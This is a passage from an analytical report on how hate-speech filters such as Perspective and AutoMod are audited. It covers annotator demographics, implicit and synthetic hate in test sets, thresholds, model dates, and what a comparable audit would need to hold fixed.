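The researchers then simulated moderation teams. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew 20 respondents as moderators. For each comment the team had rated, one randomly chosen moderator who had rated it decided whether to remove it. The researchers then measured how far average toxicity fell, using each group's own ratings. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women shrank from 22.5% to 12%.

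A team that matched the US population did not produce equal results either. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four realistic teams tested, at 10.6% to 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users also had a smaller reduction than other users until they made up about 40% of the team. When a majority of five moderators made each decision, they had to make up about 70% of the team to close the gap.

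Part of this effect may come from the simulation's design. Each comment has only about five ratings, so a Black moderator's rating will often be the only one from a Black respondent. The simulation would then use the same person's opinions both to remove the comment and to measure the benefit to Black users. This probably does not explain the whole effect, because the pattern also appeared under six other decision rules, which relied largely on predicted decisions.

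Chen and Lee measured how toxic Black respondents found all the comments, whoever they attacked, so the results also do not show that hate against Black people stays online more often. Their study is better evidence that the choice of annotators can change a test's labels, and therefore any detection rate based on them.

### Synthetic text and implicit hate

Synthetic text can raise or lower the detection rate. Template sentences such as "I hate [group]" raise it because they are blunt. Text that people or models wrote to fool a classifier usually lowers it.

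Detection rates on ToxiGen are probably low more because the hate is implicit than because the text is machine-written. AutoMod caught 7% of the hate in ToxiGen and 6% in the Implicit Hate Corpus, which consists mainly of real tweets.

Wrong labels in ToxiGen lower the measured detection rate, but probably not by much. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed Perspective's misses on ToxiGen and HateXplain, and judged 11% of those they reviewed not hateful and were unsure about another 12%. If the same shares applied to ToxiGen alone, removing the 11% would lower Perspective's miss rate there from 75.4% to about 73%, and removing the doubtful cases too would lower it to about 70%. The correction may be larger, because the reviewers disagreed with ToxiGen's labels more often than with HateXplain's.

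Two audits that both report results on ToxiGen may have used different statements. Hartmann and colleagues used statements that people had rated, while Shukla and colleagues chose theirs with the help of a classifier. Comparing the 24.6% of hate that Perspective caught with the 7% that AutoMod caught is therefore not a fair way to compare the two filters.

Detection rates tend to be lower on test sets that contain more implicit hate. For filters that depend on slurs, the share of implicit hate is probably the most important difference between test sets. Perspective would catch about 65% of the hate in a mixture with three hateful comments from Civil Comments for every hateful statement from ToxiGen, but about 38% if the proportions were reversed. Length may matter too. Comments in Civil Comments average 48 words, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest that longer texts helped all five services.

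### Thresholds and dates

Researchers can raise a filter's detection rate almost as high as they like by lowering its threshold, and using the same threshold on every dataset does not make the rates comparable. In the 2024 audit, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen and 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain at the same threshold. This difference in how readily it flagged text accounts for some of the gap between its miss rates on the two datasets.

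The date of a test matters because companies update their filters, often without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues found a model date for only two of the five services, Google's (March 2023) and OpenAI's (August 2023). They call their results a snapshot in time. A later test may find a higher detection rate because the company has improved its filter, or because the company has since trained it on the public test set, as may have happened with Perspective and Civil Comments.

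If a filter isn't updated, its detection rate falls over time as new slang and coded terms appear. An old test set won't show this decline, because it contains none of the new terms. *HATEDAY*'s tweets are more than four years old, so they cannot show how well a filter handles coded terms used in 2026.

### What a comparable audit would hold fixed

To compare filters, researchers would have to send all of them the same messages within the same few weeks and record each filter's version. They could then set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged the same share of everyday harmless posts, say 1%, and compare detection rates. They couldn't set such a threshold for a tool like AutoMod, which gives verdicts instead of scores, so they would have to report its detection rate and false positive rate together.

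Comparing detection rates between groups is harder, because people attack different groups in different ways. Researchers would need to collect the messages about each group from the same sites, by the same method and over the same period, and report separate detection rates for hate with and without slurs. Otherwise, a gap between two groups' rates could come from the filter, the way people attack each group or the way the researchers collected the messages.

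The audit would also need about 385 hateful messages per group to estimate a detection rate near 50% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and about 770 if it reports hate with and without slurs separately. Random sampling alone would be far too expensive, because if 0.7% of posts are hateful and 5% of those attack disabled people, annotators would have to read about 1.1 million posts to find 385 such attacks.

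Combining a targeted search with a random sample, as Koch and colleagues did, is more practical. The targeted search finds enough hateful messages to measure each detection rate, and the random sample shows how common each kind of hate is. The random sample would supply the weights missing from the Twitch audit, although it would still have to be large to cover the groups targeted least often.

Researchers disagree about whether every audit should use the same definition and test set. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, argues that researchers should fit each evaluation to its purpose, while an earlier survey it discusses favours shared benchmarks. Penalising Twitch for allowing something its rules permit makes little sense, but if every platform gets its own test, nobody can compare the results.

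Annotators could get around this by recording the facts that definitions depend on, instead of a single label. For each message, they would note the group and trait under attack, any claim or demand in the message, and whether the writer endorses it. Melis and colleagues' 14 elements could be a starting point. Researchers could then apply Twitch's rules, Meta's rules or a shared definition to the same messages and calculate a detection rate under each.

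Annotators should have the same instructions for every group, and each panel should include members of the group under attack. If the researchers published every annotator's vote, others could check whether a gap in detection rates between two groups remained when they counted only messages on which all annotators agreed. The messages should stay private until the audit is over, so that no company can train its filter on them.
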